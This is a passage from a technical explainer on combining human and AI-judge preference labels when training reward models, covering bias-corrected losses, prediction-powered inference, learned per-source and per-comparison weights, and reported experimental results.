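Let z be the human label and ẑ the AI label. The AI comparisons, set A, have only ẑ. The human comparisons, set H, now need both. The corrected loss starts from the average loss on the AI comparisons and adds the average difference that the human labels make on H:

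corrected loss = (1/n_A) · Σ_(i in A) ℓ(h_i, ẑ_i) + (1/n_H) · Σ_(i in H) [ ℓ(h_i, z_i) − ℓ(h_i, ẑ_i) ]

This is unbiased for a fixed model if H and A are random samples from the same population of pairs. Let R be the expected loss with human labels and M the expected loss with AI labels. The first term has expectation M and the second has expectation R − M, so their sum has expectation R. Because M cancels, this holds for any loss ℓ and whatever mistakes the judge makes. For the pair above, the AI part contributes 0.2 and the correction 0.7 − 0.2, which gives 0.7 and a margin of 0.85, compared with −0.64 from pooling.

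R includes the annotators' own mistakes. If the human labels have a flip rate of 0.15, the corrected margins shrink just as they would in training on human labels alone.

With the Bradley-Terry loss, the difference in square brackets is zero when the two labels agree and −z·h when they don't. A human comparison therefore affects this loss only if the person disagreed with the judge. It then pushes the margin towards the person's choice with the same force regardless of the margin's size.

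### Conditions for the correction to work

The judge also has to label the human pairs, with the same prompt and settings as for the rest. This costs about $180 for the 45,000 human pairs in the running example, based on the earlier guesses about token counts.

The human-labelled pairs must be a random sample. If a team sends annotators only the pairs that were difficult for its AI judge, it will measure the error rate on difficult pairs and then apply that rate to all pairs.

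The judge must not have been trained on the human pairs. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which applies the corrected loss to image-generation models, explains why. A judge that has learned the human labels reproduces them on H, so the measured difference between its labels and the human ones shrinks to zero while its errors on A remain. Using an off-the-shelf judge is the easier way to avoid this. Another way is to train the judge on half of the human pairs and use the other half for the correction, but this weakens both when human labels are scarce.

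Often the two sets of responses come from different models, and then H and A are not samples of the same population. Xia and colleagues handle this in debiased DPO (DDPO), their version of the corrected loss, by multiplying each difference on H by a density ratio:

w = [ π_A(y₁|x) / π_H(y₁|x) ] · [ π_A(y₂|x) / π_H(y₂|x) ]

Here π_A is the model that generated the responses in the AI-labeled set, and π_H is the model that generated those in the human-labeled set. A human-labeled pair that π_A would have produced twice as often as π_H counts double, so the weighted human-labeled pairs resemble the AI-labeled pairs on average.

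These ratios can be extreme for long texts. If π_A gives each token of a 200-token response a 2% higher probability, the response is 52 times as likely under π_A, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 2,750. A few pairs can then dominate the correction. The formula also covers only the responses, so a difference in prompts needs another factor. It is much simpler to draw the human-labelled pairs at random from the pool that the judge will label. Pham and colleagues usually did this and found little gain from giving each pair its own weight.

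### Prediction-powered inference and the tunable version

The idea comes from statistics. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute valid confidence intervals from a few trusted measurements and many machine predictions. To estimate an average, the method takes the mean prediction over the large sample and subtracts the mean prediction error on the small sample with trusted measurements. Survey statisticians already knew this as the difference estimator, and the paper extended it to regression coefficients and other quantities that minimise a convex loss. In one application, showing that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human-labelled images with this method and 449 without machine predictions.

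The variance of the estimated average is

(variance of the prediction errors)/n + (variance of the predictions)/N

where n is the number of trusted measurements and N the number of predictions. When N is large, nearly all of it comes from the first term. If the predictions are poor, their errors vary more than the measurements themselves do, and the corrected estimate is worse than one that ignores the predictions. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a weight λ on the AI part:

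corrected loss = human loss on H + λ · [ AI loss on A − AI loss on H ]

Each loss is an average over its set, and "AI loss" means the loss with AI labels. The bracket has expectation zero, so the loss is unbiased for every λ. At λ = 0 it doesn't use the AI labels, and at λ = 1 it equals the loss given above. Pham and colleagues average the AI part over all pairs, including the human-labeled ones, which is equivalent to setting λ = n_A/(n_H + n_A).

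The best λ depends on variances that are unknown before training. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) adjusts λ after every step to keep the squared size of the gradient small. In the paper's analysis, the best λ falls towards zero as the AI labels get worse.

### Training targets of 4 and −3

Pham and colleagues show how the correction acts on a single pair. Write the labels as targets, 1 if A is better and 0 if B is, with y for the human label and ŷ for the AI label. The Bradley-Terry loss is linear in the target, so the terms for a human-labelled pair combine into one ordinary loss with the target

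ŷ + (n_H + n_A)/n_H · (y − ŷ)

Suppose a quarter of the pairs have human labels, which makes the multiplier 4. If the person and the judge agree, the target is the usual 1 or 0. If the judge chose B and the person chose A, the target is 0 + 4 · (1 − 0) = 4. If the judge chose A and the person chose B, the target is 1 + 4 · (0 − 1) = −3.

These targets make sense because the checked pairs also stand in for the pairs that no person checked. If everyone prefers A on 100 similar pairs but the judge always picks B, the 75 unchecked pairs have target 0 and the 25 checked pairs have target 4. The average is 1, which is the correct target for these pairs.

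No probability can reach 4, however, so training keeps increasing the margin on such a pair. At a margin of 0.8, the derivative of the loss is 0.690 − 4 = −3.31, compared with −0.31 for an ordinary label favouring A. At very large margins, the derivative for this pair is still −3, so the loss has no lower bound. It therefore needs the same early stopping or penalty on large margins as the unbiased noise-corrected loss.

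Margins can grow without limit even when the network doesn't memorise individual pairs. If the judge picks B at random on 40% of those 100 pairs, the average target is still 1 in expectation, but it has a standard deviation of 0.085 because the number of errors among the checked pairs varies. The average target exceeds 1 in nearly half of all samples, and no finite margin then fits it.

The targets grow in magnitude as human labels get rarer. They are 3.4 and −2.4 in the running example, and 111 and −110 with 1,000 human and 110,000 AI comparisons. In the second case, a batch of 128 pairs contains about one human comparison, so most of the correction comes in occasional large updates. Drawing a fixed number of human pairs for every batch and averaging each source separately makes training steadier.

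### What removing the bias costs

The near-tie calculation used for source weights also gives the price of unbiasedness. Let r = 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which the judge agrees with people. If the human labels are perfect, the mixture orders near-ties as well as this many error-free labels:

N = n_H / (1 − 2λr + λ² + λ² · n_H/n_A)

The best λ is r · n_A/(n_H + n_A). The table gives N, in thousands, for the sizes in the running example, where the 45,000 human comparisons alone give N = 45.

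| Judge's agreement with people | Pooling | Best source weight | Correction, λ = 1 | Correction, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68.12% | 46.5 | 59.4 | 26.7 | 49.6 |
| 80% | 79.5 | 84.6 | 37.2 | 60.4 |
| 90% | 114.1 | 115.4 | 55.6 | 82.4 |

The columns for pooling and source weights assume random errors. The two correction columns hold, roughly, whatever the errors depend on.

With these sizes, the full correction is worse than discarding the AI labels unless the judge agrees with people on more than 85% of pairs, and Gemini agrees on only 68%. With the best λ (0.26 for Gemini), the correction always helps a little. But if the errors are random, a plain source weight helps much more, because it uses the AI labels as evidence about the right answer. The corrected loss uses them only to reduce the noise in an estimate based on the human labels.

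Adding more AI labels doesn't solve this. With the best λ and unlimited labels from Gemini, the mixture would be worth 51.8. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the variance of any such unbiased gradient has a floor proportional to 1/n_H, except in a special case of perfect correlation.

Some bias can therefore be worth accepting. With v = 4,000, as before, and a flip rate of 0.319 for the judge, the best source weight performs better than the best λ until the typical bias in a margin reaches about 0.8. But choosing that weight requires an estimate of the bias, and the most biased pairs may still end up in the wrong order.

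ABC-Align combines the two approaches. It multiplies the human loss by a number κ between 0 and 1 and fills the gap with AI labels, which leaves 1 − κ of the judge's bias in place. With plentiful AI labels the best value is

κ = B² / (B² + S/n_H)

where B is the size of the bias in the gradient and S/n_H is the variance floor. A badly biased judge or a large human sample pushes κ towards 1, which is the unbiased correction. The method estimates what it needs from the human-labelled pairs and adjusts κ and λ as training proceeds.

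### Tests on language models

Xia and colleagues tested DDPO on film reviews, summaries of forum posts, and dialogue. They flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate an AI judge, then restored the correct label on a random 20% of the pairs. They compared DDPO with DPO trained on the pooled labels and with DPO trained on a fully correct dataset. For the reviews, a sentiment classifier measured how often the trained model beat the initial model. For the other tasks, an AI judge compared the trained model's outputs with reference responses.

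In a further dialogue test, the errors came from a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, which supplied the AI labels. The much larger Qwen3-30B stood in for people and also judged the results. The two models agreed on 62.4% of pairs. The table shows win rates in percent. Temperature controls how random the generated text is.

| Task | Pooled | DDPO | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
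| Summaries, temperature 0.1 | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Summaries, temperature 1.0 | 45.5 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.1 | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.7 | 59.0 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| Dialogue, real model errors, temperature 0.1 | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |
| Dialogue, real model errors, temperature 0.7 | 74.5 | 79.8 | 84.5 |

The first five rows contain random label flips but no systematic bias, so DDPO's strong results there don't show that it can correct such bias. The flips shrink the pooled margins to 36% of their true size, and DDPO restores them. Given the right flip rate, rDPO also restores them without any human labels, but Xia and colleagues didn't include it. They also left out DPO on the correct 20% alone, which, by the near-tie formula, should beat both pooling and the full correction in this set-up. Without those two baselines, we can't tell whether DDPO's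 use of the AI labels helped.

In the last two rows, which are more relevant, DDPO closed 53–60% of the gap between pooling and fully correct labels, compared with 77% or more when the errors were random. The density-ratio weights remain untested, because both sets of responses came from the same source in every test, so the true weight was 1.

The same paper proposes debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), which drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. During training, the model writes new responses, and the judge estimates how often they beat the starting model's. DIPO corrects this estimate by subtracting the judge's average error on the human-labeled pairs, which are reweighted to resemble the new responses. In theory, errors in the judge and errors in the density ratios used for reweighting enter the leading error term only as a product, so a good estimate of one can make up for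 a poor estimate of the other.

On the film reviews, DIPO had a win rate of 87.4%, against 79.9% for pooling and 96.4% with correct labels. Adding a separate estimate from the human labels alone, which in effect gives them more weight, raised DIPO's win rate to 89.6%. On summaries at temperature 0.1, the same addition raised it more, from 71.7% to 77.6%. This fits the variance calculation, in which the full correction relies too heavily on a weak judge.

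Frankel and colleagues include a human-only baseline, which the DDPO tests lack. They trained the scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the Skywork preference dataset, whose labels they treat as human. They kept those labels on 5% of the pairs and took the rest from weaker reward models. The weaker models' disagreements with the original labels clustered on length and formatting, so this test does involve systematic bias. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs, in percent.

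| Source of AI labels | Agreement | Human only | Pooled | Corrected, tuned λ | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82 | 66 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74 | 66 | 68 | 71 | 78 |
| GPT-2 Large | 66 | 66 | 64 | 70 | 73 |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50 | 66 | 55 | 66 | 71 |

The correction barely beat pooling when the AI judge was good, but its advantage grew as the judge got worse. When the AI labels were useless, the correction matched the human-only result, while pooling lost 11 points. An unbiased loss with a tuned λ should behave this way, and these results are the best evidence so far that the correction works on errors that aren't random.

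ABC-Align's lead is harder to interpret. It gained 5 points even with labels from an untrained scoring layer, which contain no information about preferences. Pulling a model towards arbitrary labels can reduce overfitting, as Stein's paradox suggests, so part of the gain in the other rows may also come from regularization. A human-only model with a well-chosen penalty on its parameters would be a fairer baseline. The table also has no error bars.

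### Tests on image models

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the larger SDXL, on 1,250 human and 3,750 AI comparisons. The AI labels came from Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes both text and images, and they matched human labels on about 80% of pairs. The errors were systematic. Qwen tended to pick images that kept to the requested artistic style, while people often chose the more photorealistic one even if it ignored part of the prompt.

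The experiments used two datasets, FiFA and HPDv2. The table gives PickScores, which come from a model trained to predict people's choices between images. Higher scores are better.

| Model and dataset | Human only (1,250) | Pooled | Corrected | All human (5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, FiFA | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| SDXL, FiFA | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| SD1.5, HPDv2 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
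| SDXL, HPDv2 | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

On FiFA, the correction matched training on four times as many human labels, and pooling did not. On HPDv2, pooling did about as well as the correction, and slightly better with SD1.5. But even quadrupling the human labels hardly changed the score on HPDv2, so that dataset is a weak test of any of the methods.

The corrected models' PickScores had a standard deviation below 0.01 over 15 test runs with different random seeds. The seeds seem to have affected only the generation of the test images, so scores could vary more between training runs.

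The pooled baseline may weight human comparisons more heavily than simple pooling would. The paper defines the baseline's loss as the average over human pairs plus the average over AI pairs, which gives each source half of the total and each human comparison three times the weight of an AI comparison. It doesn't specify whether the training batches followed that formula or were drawn from the combined data, in which case human pairs would have 25% of the weight.

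Using SD1.5 and FiFA-style data, Pham and colleagues kept the number of human labels at about 1,250 and raised the number of AI labels from 3,800 to 98,800. The pooled score rose from 21.71 to 21.82 at 8,800 AI labels, then fell to 21.69. The decline looks more like the result of simple pooling than of a fixed half share, which should have kept the AI labels from swamping the human ones, but the differences are small. The corrected score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96, so adding AI labels did no harm but brought almost no gain, as expected from the variance floor.

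The strangest result came from using labels from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a caption. These labels agreed with human labels only about half the time, no better than guessing. By the near-tie formula, adding them should make 1,250 human labels only as useful as about 710. Yet on SD1.5 with FiFA, the corrected loss scored 21.90 with CLIP's labels, well above the 21.76 with human labels alone and almost equal to the score with Qwen's labels.

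This gain appeared in only one of four settings. With SDXL on FiFA the corrected score equalled the human-only score, and on HPDv2 it was slightly lower for both models. Another result from the setting with the gain also suggests that label quality doesn't explain it. When Pham and colleagues replaced the AI labels with human labels and flipped 20% at random, the corrected loss scored 21.72. Those labels agreed with people as often as Qwen's and far more often than CLIP's, but the score was lower than with either of them or with human labels alone.

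One possible cause is that the human-only baseline overfit. The paper gives a single schedule for SD1.5, 1,000 steps of 128 pairs. If the human-only run followed it, each human pair appeared about 100 times, compared with about 26 times in the corrected run. Extra pairs alone can't explain the correction's advantage, because pooling the human labels with CLIP's used the same pairs and scored only 21.46. Stopping the human-only run at its best point on held-out pairs would show how much of the advantage remains.

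## Learning weights from a human-labelled validation set

The corrected loss needs human and AI labels on the same pairs. A team can avoid this by setting aside some trusted human comparisons as a validation set and searching for the training weights that produce the lowest loss on it. The team can use anything from one weight per source to one weight per comparison.

### The two-level problem

Let θ be the model's parameters and V the average Bradley-Terry loss on the validation set. The problem has two levels, because judging a set of weights requires a model trained with them:

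choose w ≥ 0 to minimise V(θ(w)), where θ(w) minimises Σ_i w_i · ℓ(h_i, z_i)

In principle, such weights can correct errors that depend on content. Suppose that, for some kind of pair, a fraction q of the training labels favour A. If labels for A have weight w₊ and labels for B have weight w₋, the fitted margin is

log(q/(1 − q)) + log(w₊/w₋)

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) proves that under ideal conditions the best weights make the learned margin equal to log(p/(1 − p)), the margin that error-free labels would give. In the earlier example, people favoured the short, correct answer A with probability p = 0.7, but only a share q = 0.345 of the pooled labels favoured it. To correct this, labels for A would need 4.4 times the weight of labels for B. A source weight can't do that, because it applies equally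 to all labels from the same source, whichever answer they favour.

The proof assumes that a pair's chance of entering the validation set doesn't depend on its label. A team breaks this condition if it keeps only the pairs on which two annotators agree. When 70% of people prefer A, both annotators choose A 49% of the time and B 9% of the time, so 84% of the remaining labels favour A, and the team would fit the weights to 0.84 instead of 0.7.

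The other ideal condition is that the weights can take any value for each pair and label. A real training set usually contains each pair once, with one label, so nobody can compute q for a single pair. The methods below all have to share information between similar pairs.

### Starting with a grid

With one weight per source, the only unknown is the ratio of the human weight to the AI weight. The grid from the section on fixed weights is the simplest way to find it. It needs five training runs, which can run in parallel.

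A grid search becomes impractical as the number of weights grows. With five values per ratio, splitting the AI comparisons into coding and everything else gives two ratios and 25 runs. Separate weights for ten topics in each source give 19 ratios and about 19 trillion runs.

*Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) describes a middle option that treats fine-tuning as a black box. The method trains one model at the current weights, then one more for each weight with only that weight changed. The differences between the trained models show how each weight affects the model's parameters, and the method combines them with the validation gradient to update the weights. Each update takes d + 1 training runs for d weights, so 20 weights take 21 runs. The paper applies the method to weighting Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data for a 1-billion-parameter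 Llama model. It suits a team that can't modify its training code, but it has no clear advantage over grid search for tuning a single ratio.

The gradient methods estimate the effect of all the weights at once, from inside a training run.

### One-step reweighting

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, replace the full training run with a single step. Let g_i be the gradient of training pair i's loss and G the average gradient on a batch of validation pairs. A step of size s with weights w_i changes the parameters to

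θ_new = θ − s · Σ_i w_i · g_i

By the chain rule, the derivative of the validation loss with respect to one weight, taken where all the weights are zero, is

∂V(θ_new)/∂w_i = −s · (G · g_i)

Raising w_i therefore lowers the validation loss if the dot product G · g_i is positive, that is, if training on pair i moves the parameters in a direction that also helps on the validation pairs. The method sets each weight to G · g_i and replaces negative values with zero, because negative weights would train the model to get those examples wrong, which tends to be unstable. It then divides the weights by their total so that they sum to one within the batch, takes the real training step with them, and repeats this for the next batch.

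For preference pairs, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is −z(1 − σ(zh)) times the gradient of the margin. The dot product of a training pair i and a validation pair j is therefore

z_i · z_j · (1 − σ(z_i h_i)) · (1 − σ(z_j h_j)) · (∇h_i · ∇h_j)

Only z_i, z_j and the last factor can be negative. If the two pairs differ in similar ways, so that ∇h_i · ∇h_j is positive, the training label gains weight when it agrees with the validation label and loses weight otherwise.

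Consider a linear reward model with two features, correctness and length, at the start of training, when every margin is zero. Suppose the validation pairs would move the parameters by (0.3, −0.05), strongly towards correctness and slightly against length. A batch contains three training pairs.

| Training label | Direction of its step | Dot product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, for a correct answer over a longer wrong one | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.175 | 0.58 |
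| AI, for a long wrong answer over a shorter correct one | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.175 | 0 |
| AI, for an answer that is both correct and longer | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.42 |

The method drops the AI label that followed length over correctness and keeps the other one.

Training takes about three times as long as usual. Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with 40% label noise. The errors were random in one version, while in the other, images from every class could be mislabelled as one particular class, which is closer to the errors of a judge with a systematic bias. They learned the weights using 1,000 clean images for the random errors and 10 per class for the errors towards a single class. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

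| Errors and dataset | Equal weights | Equal weights, then fine-tuning on the clean images | Random weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, CIFAR-10 | 68.0 | 78.7 | 86.1 | 86.9 |
| Random, CIFAR-100 | 50.7 | 54.5 | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| One-sided, CIFAR-10 | 59.5 | 82.8 | 69.5 | 86.7 |
| One-sided, CIFAR-100 | 37.8 | 54.2 | 36.6 | 59.3 |

Random weights, drawn anew for each batch without using the clean images, did almost as well as learned ones on CIFAR-10 with random errors. They probably work by making it harder for the network to memorise wrong labels. With one-sided errors, the learned weights were 17 to 23 points better than random ones. Any test of learned weights on artificial random flips should include random weights as a baseline, since much of the apparent gain may not come from the validation set.

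### Learning a function for the weights

One-step reweighting calculates the weights from scratch for every batch and then discards them. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a small second network that persists from batch to batch. This network has one hidden layer of 100 units and maps an example's loss to a weight between 0 and 1. Each iteration takes a trial step of the main model, updates the weighting network to lower the validation loss after that trial step, and then takes a real step of the main model with the updated weights. The weighting network's update again depends on gradient dot products, but they now adjust a function that all the examples share.

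The network can learn whichever weighting function suits the data. Shu and colleagues found that it gave high-loss examples less weight when labels were noisy and more weight when some classes were rare.

When the data mixes human and AI comparisons, a weighting function that takes only the loss as input can give correct human labels too little weight, just as filtering by loss can remove them. Adding the label source as an input, or training one network per source, lets the function weight a high-loss human label differently from a high-loss AI label.

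Qu and colleagues adapt the idea to DPO. Their weighting network takes as input the margin between the two responses' implicit rewards and the sum of those rewards. They also offer a version that needs no trusted labels. It translates prompts into Chinese and back into English, and adjusts the weights so that the model's preferences stay the same for both versions of a prompt. They tested this with randomly flipped labels, and the gains were larger at medium and high noise rates. The version without trusted labels is unlikely to help with a biased judge, because a model that prefers long answers will usually still prefer them after the prompt is reworded.

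### One weight per source

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleBiO*, learn only one number per source, which suits the problem of mixing human and AI comparisons. Each source has a parameter λ, and a softmax turns these parameters into shares that add up to one. With two sources,

p_H = e^(λ_H) / (e^(λ_H) + e^(λ_A)) and p_A = 1 − p_H

These are source shares, not weights per comparison, so simple pooling in the running example corresponds to p_H = 0.29.

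The method avoids second derivatives by training two copies of the model. The first copy minimises the weighted training loss. The second minimises the same loss, multiplied by a large constant, plus the validation loss. Let D_H and D_A be the second copy's loss on each source minus the first copy's. Each update changes λ_H in proportion to

p_H · p_A · (D_A − D_H)

If learning from the validation set has improved the fit to human comparisons more than to AI ones, D_H is below D_A and the human share rises. The updates slow when either share is close to zero.

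To save memory, the algorithm updates only a random block of each copy's parameters at a time. Pan and colleagues ran it on a 32-billion-parameter model with eight H100 GPUs. They weighted datasets of instructions and mathematics problems rather than preference pairs. In a small test with GPT-2, one source had 1,000 clean examples and the other had 9,000 whose answers had been replaced with a full stop. The method moved nearly all the weight to the clean source.

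*Select-then-differentiate* (Masiha, Shen and colleagues, 2026) repeats this test and another in which the right answer was also known. The second test's sources were Chinese and English instructions, and 60% of the validation and test data were Chinese. The paper compares ScaleBiO with its own method, HG-MS, which trains several candidate models at each update and uses the one with the lowest validation loss to adjust the weights. HG-baseline is the same method with a single candidate.

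| Test and method | Learned share of the clean or Chinese source | Validation loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and corrupted (right answer 1.0): equal shares | 0.500 | 2.571 | 2.610 |
| ScaleBiO | 0.922 | 2.336 | 2.443 |
| HG-baseline | 0.930 | 2.427 | 2.454 |
| HG-MS | 0.962 | 2.403 | 2.437 |
| Chinese and English (right answer 0.6): equal shares | 0.500 | 2.430 | 2.407 |
| ScaleBiO | 0.623 | 2.339 | 2.371 |
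| HG-baseline | 0.540 | 2.327 | 2.307 |
| HG-MS | 0.514 | 2.323 | 2.298 |

All three methods identified the corrupted source. In the language test, ScaleBiO came closest to the true mixture but had a higher test loss than the other two. Masiha and colleagues point out that the goal is a low loss, not recovering the true mixture. HG-MS ended with a share of 0.514, hardly different from equal shares, yet its test loss was 0.109 lower. Such a small change in the mixture can't plausibly account for that, so the models must also have differed in how they were trained, which may help explain ScaleBiO's higher loss. Training a new model with each set of shares, under identical settings, would show how much the shares themselves affect the loss.

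ScaleBiO's validation loss on the corrupted data is also suspiciously low. It is 0.107 below the test loss, compared with 0.034 for HG-MS, probably because one of ScaleBiO's two model copies trains on the validation set. A team should therefore not report the validation loss of a model used to find the weights.

### Metagradients through long stretches of training

A comparison's effect on the next step can differ from its effect on the finished model. To see why, consider two training steps, each on one pair:

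θ₁ = θ₀ − s · w₁ · g₁(θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − s · w₂ · g₂(θ₁)

The derivative of the final validation loss with respect to the first weight is

∂V(θ₂)/∂w₁ = −s · G(θ₂) · (I − s · w₂ · H₂) · g₁(θ₀)

where I is the identity matrix and H₂ contains the second derivatives of the second pair's loss. One-step reweighting would use G(θ₀) and leave out the bracket. The full expression, called a metagradient, uses the validation gradient at the end of training, and the bracket accounts for how the second step changes the effect of the first. After a hundred steps there is a product of about a hundred such brackets.

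Recent algorithms can compute this product exactly for moderately large models without building the matrices, and they support optimizers such as Adam as well as plain gradient descent. The choice of optimizer may matter. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) uses metagradients to train a generator of synthetic text. This worked with metagradients through Adam but failed with metagradients through plain gradient descent, even when Adam trained the final model on the resulting text.

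Driss and colleagues turn metagradients into a procedure for weighting preference data:

1. Choose a cheap training run, such as one pass over the data with a model of 0.5 billion parameters. Divide it into K segments and set every weight to 1.
2. Train through one segment with the current weights.
3. Compute the validation loss at the end of the segment and its derivative with respect to the weight of each comparison in the segment.
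4. Update the weights to w − (step size × derivative), and replace negative values with zero.
5. Continue with the next segment from the model reached so far. After the last segment, return the model to its starting parameters but keep the weights. One such pass is a meta-epoch.
6. Repeat for several meta-epochs, then use the weights to train the final model, which can be larger.

With 155,577 comparisons in batches of 128, one pass takes about 1,215 steps. Most experiments used K = 10, so each derivative covered about 120 steps. A larger K updates the weights more often for the same amount of training, but measures each comparison's effect over fewer steps. Some runs used only the sign of the derivative and moved each weight up or down by 0.1. Each comparison appears once per pass, so a weight that starts at 1 stays between 0 and 2 over ten passes.

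**Weights from text embeddings.** One weight per comparison means as many unknowns as training pairs, and no weights for data that arrive later. The alternative is to calculate each weight from the text:

w = log(1 + e^(a · φ + b))

Here φ joins three embeddings, one for the prompt and one for each of the two responses. Each embedding is a list of 1,536 numbers that a fixed OpenAI model produces to represent the text's meaning. The procedure learns the vector a and the number b, 4,609 parameters in total, and the logarithm keeps every weight positive. The chain rule converts metagradients for the individual weights into metagradients for a and b. With 45,000 human comparisons and up to 2,000 added science comparisons, this formula reached about the same test loss as separate weights.

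The formula doesn't include the label source. For a mixture, a team could add an input that is 1 for human comparisons and 0 for AI ones, which adds one parameter and acts as a learned source weight. Separate copies of a and b for each source would also let the judge's weight depend on the topic without changing the weights of human labels on that topic.

**Transfer.** To test whether the weights carry over to larger models, Driss and colleagues learned them with the 0.5-billion-parameter model on 45,000 general and 5,000 science comparisons. They then trained models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters with the weights fixed. Both the separate weights and the embedding formula lowered the test loss at every size. The formula also helped when they applied it to the full set of about 155,000 general comparisons, most of which had not been used to learn it. The only extra computation at that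 stage is computing the embeddings.

### Results of metagradient weighting

The largest improvement came on a specialised target, STEM questions (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The validation and test sets each had 6,796 pairs, labelled by qualified people or by checking whether an answer was mathematically correct. A reward model trained on all the Arena votes with equal weights had a test loss of 0.663, only slightly better than the 0.693 from giving every pair even odds. Learned weights reduced the test loss to 0.557.

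In a separate comparison, Driss and colleagues tested methods that score each training pair by its estimated influence on the target and discard the lowest-scoring pairs. The best of these, TRAK, reached a loss of 0.619 when it kept 90% of the data, while learned weights reached 0.578. Across four training sets, learned weights beat the best selection method by 0.025 to 0.041. Discarding more data increased the loss, which was between 1.02 and 1.76 for the three selection methods when they kept only 10% of the pairs. In the pairs that TracIn kept at that level, 81% of the labels favoured the shorter response, compared with 40% in the full data.

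Part of these improvements in Bradley-Terry loss may come from better-scaled margins, because the STEM labels are probably more consistent than Arena votes. Accuracy on the same test pairs would show how much the ordering improved.

Arena had flagged 10,000 votes as coming from bots or from people trying to manipulate its rankings. Driss and colleagues mixed these with 10,000 to 100,000 ordinary votes and used expert prompts as the target. The flagged votes raised the test loss, especially when there were few ordinary votes, and learned weights reversed this increase in almost every mixture. The procedure gradually lowered the weights of the flagged votes, although nothing in the input identified them. This is encouraging for AI judges, whose errors are also easier to detect from their effects than by inspection.

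The validation objective can differ from the training loss. Arena uses votes to rank language models, so Driss and colleagues also chose weights to make the reward model's average scores rank the models in the right order. They replaced the comparison "model j scores above model i" with a logistic function of the difference in scores, because ranks change in jumps and have no useful derivative. The table shows the rank correlation on held-out models, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

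| Training loss | Goal of the weights | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | none (equal weights) | 0.541 |
| Bradley-Terry | low Bradley-Terry loss | 0.565 |
| Smoothed rank correlation | none (equal weights) | 0.325 |
| Bradley-Terry | high rank correlation | 0.625 |

Training directly on the smoothed ranking made the result much worse, but using it to choose the weights helped. Over nine other choices of held-out models, the median correlation was 0.83 with equal weights, 0.88 with weights chosen for the Bradley-Terry loss and 0.95 with weights chosen for ranking. An embedding formula learned on 50,000 pairs and applied to 92,000 raised the correlation from 0.648 to 0.915. Rank correlation ignores the scale of the scores, so these correlations are the better evidence that learned weights can improve the order of a reward model's scores and not just their scale.

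On 77,000 Arena votes, learned weights needed 58.3 GPU-hours to reach a lower test loss (0.635) than any method that used less compute. On 30,000 ordinary and 10,000 bot votes, they needed 48.8 GPU-hours and reached a loss of 0.637. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, 58.3 GPU-hours cost $175, the price of about 135 human comparisons. The computation is cheap for a model this small. The main difficulty is the engineering, since few training libraries support metagradients.

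### How learned weights fail

**Overfitting to the validation set.** With one weight per comparison, the procedure fits up to 155,577 numbers to a few thousand validation pairs. It overfitted on the expert target, which had 3,000 validation pairs and 547 test pairs. When Driss and colleagues trained on all the Arena votes, the test loss fell for the first few weight updates, then rose while the validation loss kept falling. The same happened when they trained on 60,000 or 100,000 ordinary votes and the bot votes.

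To guard against overfitting, they used a separate set of only 100 pairs to decide when to stop. If the difference in loss between two models has a standard deviation of 0.2 from pair to pair, 100 pairs measure the average difference with a standard error of 0.02, which is nearly as large as some of the leads over TRAK. Using fewer weights addresses overfitting more directly. A single ratio between two sources can hardly overfit a few hundred pairs, and the risk for a formula with 4,609 parameters is somewhere in between.

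*A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (Ivanova and Ablin, 2023) explains why learned weights can concentrate almost entirely on a few examples. It studies algorithms that save time by updating the model and the weights together. The weights sum to one, and each update multiplies a weight by exp(step size × the example's alignment with the validation gradient).

If the model changes slowly, the same examples stay best aligned and their advantage compounds. If one example's exponent is larger than another's by 0.05 at every update, after 200 updates its weight has grown by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to the other. The model then learns from very few examples and generalises badly.

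Ivanova and Ablin demonstrate this with a linear regression. Half the training data follow one rule and half follow another, and the validation data follow only the first. When they fitted the model fully before each weight update, the weights were nearly uniform over the relevant half and close to zero elsewhere. When they updated the model and weights together, only a few weights stayed above zero and the fitted rule was less accurate. Larger weight steps made this worse. They also prove that when the model moves much faster than the weights, the joint method follows the same path as full fitting but takes a long time.

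The procedure of Driss and colleagues has several features that should make collapse less likely. It trains for many steps between updates, starts the model afresh on every pass and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, so one comparison can gain without others losing. A team can check for collapse by computing the effective number of examples,

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

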